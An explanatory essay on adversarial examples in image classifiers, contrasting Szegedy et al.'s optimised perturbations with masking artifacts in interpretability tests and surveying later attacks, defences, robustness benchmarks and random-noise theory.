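# Adversarial examples in Szegedy et al. (2013) and how they differ from masking artifacts

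## Images, masks and what counts as an artifact

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, by a search against a machine-learning model, so that the model gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied image classifiers, which label pictures as, for example, "car" or "ostrich". They found changes to photographs that a person can hardly see but that made a network give the wrong label.

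Classifiers also fail when someone covers part of a picture with black, grey or blur. Researchers do this to learn which parts of a picture a network relies on, but the covering itself can cause errors. A masking artifact is a change in the model's output caused by the look of the masked area rather than by the loss of the information it held. Unlike the perturbations in Szegedy et al. (2013), the mask is not found by searching for something that fools the network. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, used this contrast to justify a way of measuring masking damage. Whether the contrast justifies that method depends on how each kind of damage arises.

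### From pixels to scores

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 800 by 600 pixels has three integers between 0 and 255 for every pixel, one each for red, green and blue, and a program can join all 1.44 million into a single vector. The Stanford lecture *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. For the class "dog", the lecture's weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, which gives a score of 437.9. Every class has its own weights and therefore its own score, or logit. A deep network replaces the single sum with many layers of such sums, with nonlinear steps between them, but it also ends in one logit per class.

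The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In another of the lecture's examples, logits of 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and then 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00 after the division. The correct class has probability 0.13, so the classifier is wrong. The loss, which measures how wrong it is, is −log 0.13, or 2.04. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, whereas a search for an adversarial example keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels.

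For that, one needs to know which way to change them. The gradient of a score is the list of its rates of change, one for each pixel value. In the toy example the gradient of the dog score is simply the list of weights: add 1 to the first pixel and the score rises by 1.5, add 1 to the fourth and nothing happens. In a deep network the rates differ from image to image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore approximated the score S of a class near one given image x₀ by a linear function,

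S(x) ≈ w·x + b,

where w is the gradient at x₀. A single backward pass through the network yields all of w. The approximation is good only close to x₀, and a mask that blacks out a third of the picture is nowhere near close. Where it does hold, a large entry in w marks a pixel at which a small change moves the score a lot. The gradient can thus serve as a map of what the score is sensitive to, and equally well as a set of directions for pushing the score up or down. Both uses matter here.

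Szegedy et al. (2013) measure the size of a change to an image by its distortion, the root-mean-square change per pixel value, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a change r with n entries, the distortion is the L2 norm, √(r₁² + … + rₙ²), divided by √n, because the norm grows with the number of entries. The handwritten digits from MNIST have 784 pixels each, so √n is 28. Shifting every pixel of a digit by 0.1 gives a norm of 2.8 and a distortion of 0.1. Turning a quarter of the pixels from white to black and leaving the rest unchanged gives a norm of 14 and a distortion of 0.5.

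Distortion measures only the size of a change, so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether somebody masked an image or optimised a perturbation for it. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one partly covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted, all at the same pixel distance from the original.

### Masks and fills

A mask is a map over the image that marks which pixels to keep and which to replace. Brocki and Chung write the masked image P as

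P = X⊙M + A⊙(1−M).

X is the original image, and M is the mask, which is 1 for each pixel to keep and 0 for each pixel to replace. A is a second image that supplies the replacement pixels, called the fill, which can be black, the mean colour, noise, or a blurred copy of X. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication.

The fill matters even for the four-pixel dog. Masking the second pixel, which has value 231, and filling it with black changes the image to (56, 0, 24, 2) and lowers the score from 437.9 to 137.6. Filling the same pixel with the mean of the four original pixels, 78.25, lowers the score only to 239.3. A classifier needs a number in every position, and no number means that the pixel is missing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys methods that divide the credit for a prediction among the input features. It makes the general point that such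 methods always depend on some choice of what absence means, and that different choices can give different answers for the same model and prediction. The survey also allows mask values between 0 and 1, which blend the image with the fill.

Brocki and Chung observe that a slight blur creates almost no artifacts but also removes almost no information. A wider blur removes more information and is more likely to create artifacts, and a very wide one turns the image into nearly a single flat colour. They required accuracy to fall to zero when the whole image was blurred, and settled on a Gaussian filter of radius 14 for images of 224 by 224 pixels. This requirement guards against a blur that leaves too much information behind, but it doesn't limit artifacts.

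### Testing an importance estimator

In this line of work, researchers mask images to test importance estimators, which are methods that score each pixel by how much it matters to a prediction. The simplest is the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues, which takes the gradient of the class score and gives each pixel the largest absolute value among its three colour channels. Other estimators average the gradient over noisy copies of the image, or along a path from a black image to the real one. Their maps often differ, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that nobody would need to estimate importance if they already knew which pixels mattered to a network.

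So the makers of these methods test them indirectly. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) ranked the regions of an image by estimated importance, then overwrote them with random values in squares of 9 by 9 pixels, starting with the most important. After each square they recorded how far the score of the predicted class had fallen. A better ranking makes the score fall faster. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and averaged the results over 5,040 images from each of three collections. Brocki and Chung call this order most-important-first (MIF) and also run the reverse, least-important-first (LIF), in which a good ranking should keep accuracy high for many steps. Similar tests are still in use. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) deletes the least relevant pixels first until 90% are gone, fills the gaps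 with the mean of each colour channel, and rates an estimator by how well the class probability is preserved.

### Lost information or artifact

Masking pixels in such a test changes the picture in two ways. It removes whatever those pixels showed, and it adds a scatter of grey dots, a block of noise or a smeared patch. Few photographs contain anything like this, so the masked image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data the network was trained on, and the network may go wrong for that reason alone. Brocki and Chung write the total fall in accuracy when the most important pixels are masked first as F = F_I + F_A, where F_I is the part due to lost information and F_A is the part due to artifacts. The test measures F, but an importance estimator deserves credit only for F_I.

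Hooker and colleagues showed how much of a drop in accuracy can come from the masking artifact. ResNet-50, a standard network, correctly labels 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design on images masked in the same way. These reached 63.53%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels evidently held enough information to label most of the pictures. Hooker and colleagues conclude that without retraining one cannot separate the quality of a ranking from the harm done by the masking itself, so they propose retraining.

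The inference needs some care because, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, the retrained network is a different network and may have learned to use clues that the original ignored. Their small artificial dataset illustrates the difficulty. Each example consists of sixteen numbers, only four of which carry any signal about the label. They masked the other twelve first, which is the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly; with retraining, it did not change until all twelve were gone. All sixteen numbers share a common noise term, and a least-squares fit gives weight to the twelve because subtracting them cancels the noise in the four. Masking the twelve removes this correction, so the early fall in accuracy is not purely an artifact, even though the masked numbers carry no signal about the label.

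"Lost information" can therefore mean information the image contained about its label, or information this particular network was using. Retraining tests for the first kind. Brocki and Chung's definition concerns the second, since they count as artifacts any fall in accuracy that is not due to removing information "relevant to the model". By their definition, the gap between 0.5% and 63.53% probably overstates the artifacts, though it is hard to believe that it overstates them by much, because the masking was random and left the network with hardly any correct answers. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in retraining results, connected with the blurriness of the importance maps. These are good reasons to estimate F_A for the original network, without retraining it.

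### Three questions in one word

Samek and colleagues distinguished masking from adversarial examples in 2015. They saw no conflict between the poor performance of gradient maps in their test and Szegedy's finding that tiny changes flip a label, because lowering a prediction by following the gradient requires moving "in a very particular direction", whereas their test looks for regions where almost any change lowers the prediction. Brocki and Chung assumed something similar. They wrote that masking artifacts "are not specific to the image", in contrast to the adversarial artifacts of Szegedy and colleagues, "which are obtained through optimization". They therefore applied masks computed for one image to another and expected the artifacts, on average, to transfer.

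The remark moves from how a pattern came about to where it has its effect, but the second doesn't necessarily follow from the first. This is easy to miss because the two papers use the word "artifact" differently. For Hooker and colleagues, an artifact is something the fill introduces. Szegedy and colleagues use the word for an accident of one training run, and deny that their perturbations are "a random artifact of learning". It helps to ask separately whether a search found the pattern, whether its effect depends on the image, and whether its effect depends on the network.

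Szegedy and colleagues adjusted pixel values until the label changed, whereas masking covers pixels with an arbitrary fill, such as grey, without any such search. But a mask built from an importance estimator is closer to an adversarial example than a random mask is, because the pixels it covers are often chosen using the network's gradient at that image, the same gradient that a search for an adversarial example would follow.

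Brocki and Chung's assumption is about whether an effect depends on the image. An effect is image-specific if it appears on the image the pattern was made for and vanishes on others. A perturbation found by a search that started from one photograph may still work on others, and the only way to find out is to add it to them. A mask made without a search may also have an image-specific effect. For example, a mask in the outline of a dog may disrupt the model's prediction just as much on a photograph of a boat, or its effect may depend on how its edges meet the dog.

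Whether an effect depends on the network is a separate question, tested by keeping the picture the same and changing the classifier. Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network can also fool another trained on different data. This finding concerns the same perturbation on the same input, so it doesn't show whether the perturbation would work on other images. For masking, the ImageNet figures give part of the answer. Under the same pixel treatment, one network had 0.5% accuracy, while networks of identical design that had trained on pictures full of grey reached 63.53%.

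## How Szegedy et al. searched for the smallest change that flips a prediction

Szegedy and colleagues asked how little one has to change an image before a network gives it a chosen wrong label. They took an image x with m pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier f that returns a label, and a target label l, such as "ostrich". They then looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x+r) = l and x+r ∈ [0,1]ᵐ.

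The condition f(x+r) = l requires the network to give the altered image the target label. The box constraint keeps every pixel value in the altered image between 0 and 1, so that it is still a valid image. The solution is the smallest change r, measured by L2 norm, that satisfies both conditions.

The problem is hard to solve in this form because a label is all or nothing. A slight change to one pixel almost always leaves the label as it was, so the label gives no hint about which way to go. The loss for the target label does give a hint, because it falls gradually as the target becomes more probable. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a term for the loss:

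minimise c|r| + loss_f(x+r, l) subject to x+r ∈ [0,1]ᵐ.

The number c is positive and sets the price of a large change relative to a high loss.

### How the search runs

For a fixed c, they minimised this sum with box-constrained L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a general-purpose optimiser. At each step, the program computes the gradient of the sum with respect to the pixel values. The gradient shows which direction lowers the sum, but how far to move depends on the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes. A full description of the curvature has one entry for every pair of pixel values, or more than 22 billion entries for a 224 by 224 colour image. L-BFGS instead estimates the curvature from its last few steps by comparing the change in the image with the change in the gradient. It then takes a step that lowers the sum while keeping every pixel value between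 0 and 1, and repeats the process until the sum stops falling.

The program then checks whether the network gives x+r the label l. The line search, an outer loop, repeats the minimisation with other values of c.

Szegedy et al. write that this line search looks for the "minimum c" that succeeds, which does not fit their printed formula. In the formula, c multiplies the size of the change r, so a larger c penalises size more heavily and yields a smaller r, until r is too small to change the label. The smallest change therefore comes from the largest c that still succeeds. "Minimum c" would be right if c multiplied the loss instead. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) restate the 2013 method with c multiplying the distance, as printed, but describe the line search as looking for the c that gives the closest adversarial example. Szegedy et al.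 presumably did this too, since minimising the printed c would have produced large changes, and theirs were tiny.

Szegedy and colleagues note that the method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, so that going downhill always leads to the lowest point. With more than two classes, even a convex loss leaves a small error, because the loss also falls when the scores of labels that were never in contention go down. A deep network's loss is not convex in the pixel values. It has many hollows, and L-BFGS descends into one of them, while a closer adversarial example may lie in another. If an r changes the label, the smallest change that does so must be that size or smaller, so the distortions in the paper are upper limits on the smallest change that flips the prediction.

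### A linear example

For a linear model with two classes, one can find the smallest change by hand. Suppose an image has 784 pixels, the size of an MNIST digit, and each of the model's weights is either 0.1 or −0.1. The model computes the score s = w·x + b and chooses class A if s is positive and class B if it is negative. In this example, the image's score is 1.4.

To reach the boundary between the classes, the change r must lower the score by 1.4, so w·r = −1.4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length ‖r‖ can alter the score by at most ‖w‖·‖r‖, and it achieves this maximum only if it points along w or directly against it. The shortest change therefore points against w:

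r = −s·w/‖w‖².

The length of w is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so r has length 1.4/2.8 = 0.5. Its distortion is 0.5/28, or about 0.018. Every pixel moves by this amount, which is about 4.5 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a slightly larger change in the same direction flips the label. The direction of r depends only on the weights, while the image affects its length through s. The same r would therefore also flip any other class A image with a score below 1.4, as long as every pixel stayed within its allowed range.

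The box constraint can make the change longer. If half the pixels are already at 0 or 1 and would have to move out of range, the other 392 have to move twice as far. The length of r then rises from 0.5 to 0.71 and the distortion from 0.018 to 0.025.

The same model shows what c does. With the usual logistic loss, and ignoring the box, the sum to minimise for a change of length t against w is c·t + log(1 + e^(1.4 − 2.8t)). Its minimum moves as follows:

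| c | Length of r | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.40 | A |
| 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.92 | A |
| 1.3 | 0.55 | −0.14 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | −1.10 | B |
| 0.28 | 1.28 | −2.20 | B |

Every c below 1.4 flips the label, and as c rises towards 1.4, the length of the change shrinks towards the true minimum of 0.5. A search for the smallest c would move down the table, towards larger and larger changes.

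### Ostriches, cars and digits

Szegedy and colleagues ran the search on AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels every altered photograph "ostrich", whatever the original showed. They chose the examples at random, without picking out the successes. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, or about 1.7 steps on the 0–255 scale of pixel values. They had to magnify the differences tenfold to display them.

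Szegedy et al. also tested QuocNet, a network with about a billion parameters that had learned its features from 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a classifier on top of its last layer to separate cars from everything else. The search found small changes to correctly classified pictures of cars that made the classifier stop recognising them. So networks that learn their features without labels can have this weakness too.

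On MNIST, Szegedy et al. compared six smaller models by measuring the average distortion needed to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Three of the models are linear and differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two have two hidden layers each, and one puts a classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input.

| Model | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
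|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The linear models in this table show that adversarial examples do not require a deep network. The two models with the lowest test error were among the easiest to fool. Strong weight decay more than doubled the required distortion, but that model got a fifth of the test digits wrong. A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 steps out of 255, which a person may well notice, though it doesn't make the digit hard to read. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on these networks.

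### What the layer bounds prove

To explain the instability, Szegedy and colleagues calculated how much each layer of AlexNet can magnify the difference between two inputs. A layer has an upper Lipschitz constant L if inputs at distance d always give outputs at most L·d apart. For a fully connected layer, they used the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For a convolutional layer, they computed this factor with a Fourier transform. Setting negative values to zero, as AlexNet does after most layers, cannot push two outputs further apart, and neither can max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood.

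Their bounds for the five convolutional layers were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and those for the three fully connected layers were 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplying them gives a bound of about 793,000 for the whole network, not counting its contrast-normalisation layers, which can add further factors.

The bound guarantees that small enough changes cannot flip the prediction. In the linear example, the score changes by at most 2.8 per unit of length, so no change shorter than 1.4/2.8 = 0.5 can flip the label, and this guarantee is exact. For AlexNet, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. If the correct logit leads the next one by 10, the lead can shrink by at most √2 × 793,000 per unit of length, so the guarantee only covers changes up to a length of about 0.000009. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing a single value by 1/255 is already a change of length 0.004.

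The number is huge partly because the product combines the worst case from every layer, but the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) also warn in *LipNeXt* that such products can be very loose bounds.

Szegedy and colleagues noted that large bounds do not show that adversarial examples exist. They also wrote that small bounds guarantee that none can appear, but a small bound alone is not enough. Dividing all the weights and constants of the last layer by 1,000 reduces the bound by the same factor, yet every image keeps its label and every adversarial example still works. The guarantee depends on the size of the top score's lead relative to the bound, so the theorem in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) uses both.

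The statistician Cosma Shalizi raised a different objection in a 2014 talk, published as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. He found the Lipschitz account unpersuasive because the constant is a global property, not a local one. It covers the worst pair of inputs anywhere in the space, including inputs that look like no photograph, whereas adversarial examples lie very close to real photographs. The objection seems right. The bounds allow for the instability, but the search showed that it occurs near real images.

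### Training on the results

Szegedy and colleagues also trained on a pool of adversarial examples mixed with the ordinary MNIST digits, continually replacing part of the pool with new examples. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units each reached a test error below 1.2%. They report about 1.6% for a network of this size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. They saw an improvement only when they also searched for small changes to the outputs of the hidden layers and trained the layers above on those.

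These error rates are for ordinary digits, so they show that the procedure improved accuracy, but not that the network became harder to fool. The method was also slow because every new example required a full L-BFGS search.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, removed this obstacle with the fast gradient sign method. It computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label once, then moves every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

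r = ε·sign(∇ₓ loss).

In the linear example, this method lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 78.4, so the method needs ε = 1.4/78.4, or about 0.018. It finds the same change as the exact solution only because all the weights have the same absolute value. If the weights differed in size, the smallest change in the L2 norm would change pixels with larger weights more, while the sign method would still change every pixel by the same amount.

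With ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made an MNIST network mislabel 89.4% of the altered digits. The distortion is 0.25, far more than any model in the 2013 table needed, so the method is faster but makes larger changes. After they trained the same kind of network on such examples, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%, but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. Unlike in the 2013 experiment, this training usually worked better when they altered the input rather than the hidden layers. They observed that when units had no upper limit on their output, the output grew so large that the added change had little effect.

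### Later searches

The 2013 search looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fast gradient sign method instead limits how much any pixel value can change and tries to increase the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. Most tests of defences now take this second approach.

Some researchers continued to look for the smallest change. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear around the current image, applies the formula from the linear example, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. Carlini and Wagner kept the 2013 idea of adding two terms but replaced the loss with a function of the logits that stops falling once the target has the highest score, so enlarging the change beyond that point only increases the sum. They multiplied this function by c, so their version does look for the smallest c that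 works. They also wrote each pixel value as a function that cannot leave the permitted range, which removes the need for a box constraint. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) called this the most effective attack for L2 distances when the attacker knows the network, but slow because of the search over c.

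Projected gradient descent works within a fixed budget, ε, for how much each pixel can change. It takes many small gradient steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each step it cuts any larger change back to ε. Such attacks can still be used to measure the smallest change that flips a prediction, by repeating them with different budgets. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes doing this with a line search followed by a binary search on ε.

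Testing a defence with a weak attack makes it look stronger than it is. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) explains that tests with projected gradient descent are often unreliable because they use a fixed step size and maximise a single function. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, combines four attacks. Two are forms of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and a third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth uses only the model's output scores, so it can expose defences that only make the gradient useless to an attacker. An image passes only if all four attacks fail. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), AutoAttack has become the standard test.

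### How well defended models hold up

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly both as they are and under every permitted change. Since nobody can try every change, researchers report the share that the model still labels correctly under a set of attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may exist.

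RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. In April 2026 the list showed the following:

- An ordinary network without a defence labelled 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack.
- A 2018 model trained on examples from projected gradient descent kept 44.04% under attack.
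- The best model kept 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered images.

Another model on the list scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but attacks adapted to its defence reduced this to 73.10%, so it ranks second. Even AutoAttack can therefore overestimate a defence's robustness.

Progress on this benchmark has been slow recently. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image, smoothed it while preserving edges, and passed it to an adversarially trained network. They reached 74.32% accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.00% under a version that accounts for the randomness. This roughly matches the best model on the leaderboard, with much less training computation. They cite an estimate that people, and therefore networks, could classify at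 most about 90% of such attacked images correctly.

Results depend heavily on the task. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best model on RobustBench classifies only 42.66% of images correctly under attack. For ImageNet, the usual perturbation budget is 4 steps out of 255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) examines four models, the strongest of which labels 79.7% of unaltered images correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack. More training data can help substantially. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a gain of 11.4 percentage points over the previous ImageNet record after adversarial training on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of web images.

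A budget of 4 steps allows a distortion of up to 0.016, more than twice the average distortion that made AlexNet label pictures as ostriches. The comparison is rough, because the 2013 search could change single pixels by more than 4 steps. Still, on most ImageNet pictures, defended models now withstand changes that are larger overall than those that made AlexNet fail. But Bunzel finds that the defended ImageNet models on the leaderboard are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than undefended models of the same design.

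Robustness to changes below a set size is also weak evidence of robustness to searches with no size limit. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator and an optimiser to find pictures that two robust models label differently, without requiring the pictures to be close to any photograph. They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures made to set one model against another, the first model agreed with individual participants only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of the other participants agreed with them at least 85% of the time.

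All these figures depend on attacks having failed. Researchers who want a guarantee have returned to the Lipschitz constant, but they now design networks to have a tight bound on it instead of computing a loose one afterwards. Hu and colleagues built such networks with up to two billion parameters, using layers that cannot increase the distance between two inputs. On ImageNet, they can prove that 41.2% of test images get the correct label and keep it under any change with an L2 norm of up to 36/255. For changes with a norm of up to 1, a second version reaches 22.4%, but it correctly labels only 41.0% of unaltered images. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a norm of 1 is a distortion of 0.0026, less than half the average that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet.

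## Why the searched-for change is so much smaller than random noise

Szegedy and colleagues compared their optimised perturbations with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number to every pixel value. These numbers average zero, so their standard deviation equals the distortion. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. A person can hardly read the resulting digits, but accuracy was still 51%. Optimised perturbations with a distortion of about 0.06, roughly a seventeenth as large, reduced accuracy to 0%.

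Weaker random noise caused few errors. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the two networks with two hidden layers still made no errors on the training digits, and at 0.3 they got 4% to 5% wrong. Three other networks mislabelled 2.0% to 2.1% of ordinary test digits and 2.2% to 2.6% of digits with noise of 0.06. Optimised perturbations of about that size made all three wrong every time. The damage therefore depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

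### Adding up over 784 pixels

In the linear example with 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and the score is 1.4. The shortest change that reaches the boundary moves every pixel by 0.018. Each pixel lowers the score by 0.0018, and because all 784 contributions have the same sign, they add up to 1.4. If each pixel instead moves by 0.018 up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n terms with random signs is typically about √n times as large as one term, so the score changes by about 28 × 0.0018, or 0.05. Random shifts would have to be 28 times larger, about 0.5 per pixel, to typically change the score by 1.4.

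With Gaussian noise one can calculate the chance of a flip exactly. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and ρ the length of the shortest change that reaches the boundary. The noise changes the score by w·r, which is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The label flips if the score falls by more than s, and since ρ = s/‖w‖,

P(flip) = Φ(−ρ/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example ρ is 0.5, which gives:

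| Noise per pixel (σ) | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|
| 0.018 | about 10⁻¹⁷² |
| 0.1 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.25 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 31% |

In a two-class linear model, random noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so no amount of noise flips more than half the cases. The calculation ignores the limits on pixel values. Clipping the noisy values to between 0 and 1 would weaken the noise and further widen the size gap between noise and the searched-for change.

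Random noise with standard deviation σ in each of an image's d pixel values has a length of about σ√d. When σ equals ρ, the length of the shortest change that flips the classification, the noise flips 16% of cases and is about √d times as long as that change. The ratio is about 28 for the 784-pixel digit and about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values.

The formula fits the 2013 control only loosely. A distortion of 0.06 on a digit corresponds to a change of length about 1.7, so with σ = 1 the formula predicts errors on about 5% of the digits, but the network misclassified 49%. Part of the difference comes from having nine wrong classes instead of one, and from digits that lie unusually close to a boundary. The noise is also probably too strong for a linear approximation around the original digit to describe the network.

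### Searching in a random part of the space

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied cases between a full search and a random change. They picked m random directions and looked for the shortest change that flips the label using only combinations of those directions. This is the ordinary search when m equals d, the number of input dimensions, and a search along a single random line when m = 1.

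For a linear model, the best change within such a subspace points against the part of w that lies in it. That part has on average m/d of the squared length of w, since no direction is favoured over another. Its length is thus about √(m/d) times ‖w‖, and the shortest permitted change is

√(d/m) · ρ.

With m = 0.01d the factor is 10, so a search limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long. Fawzi and colleagues point out that such a change may still be imperceptible in a complex picture. That depends on how small ρ is. Ten times the average distortion in the AlexNet experiment would be 0.065, or about 17 steps out of 255, which a person could probably see in a smooth sky.

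Their theorem also shows that, for two classes and m of at least 250, the factor is within about 15% of √(d/m) with a probability of at least 90%. For a single random line, the range with the same guarantee is 0.3√d to 33√d. The upper end is so high because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and cross it only very far away.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, checked the scaling with projected gradient descent on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In some tests, the attack could change only a randomly chosen set of pixel values. They plotted the success rate against the size of the permitted change, with one curve for each number of free dimensions. When they multiplied the permitted L2 size by √(m/d), the curves nearly coincided, as the linear formula predicts. On ImageNet, success dropped substantially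 only when fewer than about 10% of the pixel values were free.

Restricting the search requires an even larger change if the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Godfrey and colleagues found that the curves then line up when the budget is multiplied by m/d, without the square root, so with 1% of the pixel values free, the permitted change per pixel must be a hundred times larger. In the linear example with eight free pixels, each would have to move by 1.75, which is impossible when values run from 0 to 1. At least fourteen pixels must be free, and with exactly fourteen, each must have room to move across the full range in the right direction. This matters for masks because they also restrict a search to certain changes, though not to a random subspace.

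### When the boundary bends

The boundary between two classes of a deep network is not flat, so Fawzi and colleagues needed a condition on how much it bends. At each point of the boundary they take the largest ball that touches it there and lies entirely on one side. They do the same on the other side and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius found anywhere on that boundary, so a flat boundary has κ = 0. The condition is

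κρ ≤ (0.2/ζ) · (m/d),

where ζ is a constant close to 1 once m is in the hundreds. If it holds for every class whose boundary is near the image, the √(d/m) rule survives with somewhat wider margins, from 0.875 to 1.45 times the flat value before the theorem's other constants. Corners where the boundaries of several classes meet do not count against it.

The condition comes from simple geometry. A search in the subspace has to travel about √(d/m)·ρ to reach the boundary. Over a distance t, a sphere of radius R curves away from its tangent plane by about t²/2R. With ζ = 1, the condition requires R to be at least 5(d/m)ρ, which keeps the boundary flat to within ρ/10 over the whole range of the search. For m = 0.01d, the radius must be at least 500 times ρ. For a single random direction in a 224 by 224 colour image, it must be more than 750,000 times ρ.

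Fawzi and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through the boundaries of three networks instead of measuring κ, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions. They found the boundaries nearly flat except at the corners. The curves in one set of slices suggested that the condition held for m of about d/1000. This is encouraging for moderately restricted searches but is little evidence about m = 1, and a few slices can miss a bend in some other direction.

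They also tested the rule directly, on 1,000 images for each of four networks: two small ones for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG-F and VGG-19 for ImageNet. For each image they searched for the shortest change in the full space and in a random m-dimensional subspace, then divided the subspace length by the full-space length. At m = d/4 the average ratio was within 1% of the predicted 2. At m = d/100, where the rule predicts 10, it was 10.4 for both ImageNet networks, 10.5 for MNIST and 11.0 for CIFAR-10. The search may miss the true minimum, but the ratio is unaffected if it overestimates both lengths by the same proportion.

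Those measurements stop at one dimension in a hundred. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, covered the purely random case. They increased the noise until it flipped 1.5% of the noisy copies of an image. For a linear MNIST classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, they fitted one constant, by which the noise must be about 0.51√d times as long as the shortest change. The flat-boundary formula gives 0.46√d for this flip rate. With the same constant, they also predicted the results for VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet photographs, where the noise must be nearly 200 times as long.

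In another test on 30,000 photographs, Franceschi and colleagues put noise only on pixels that were almost white. For a flip rate of 15%, they predicted a ratio between ½√d and 2√d. Most results agreed, but the network tolerated more noise than predicted on pictures with a lot of white. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the noise was not in a random direction relative to the boundary, which the √d rule requires. Covering part of a picture with grey shifts neighbouring pixels together, so their effects on the score may not cancel.

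### What errors under noise imply

The formula for the chance of a flip also works in reverse. If noise of strength σ makes a linear model wrong with probability μ, the distance to the nearest error must be

ρ = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

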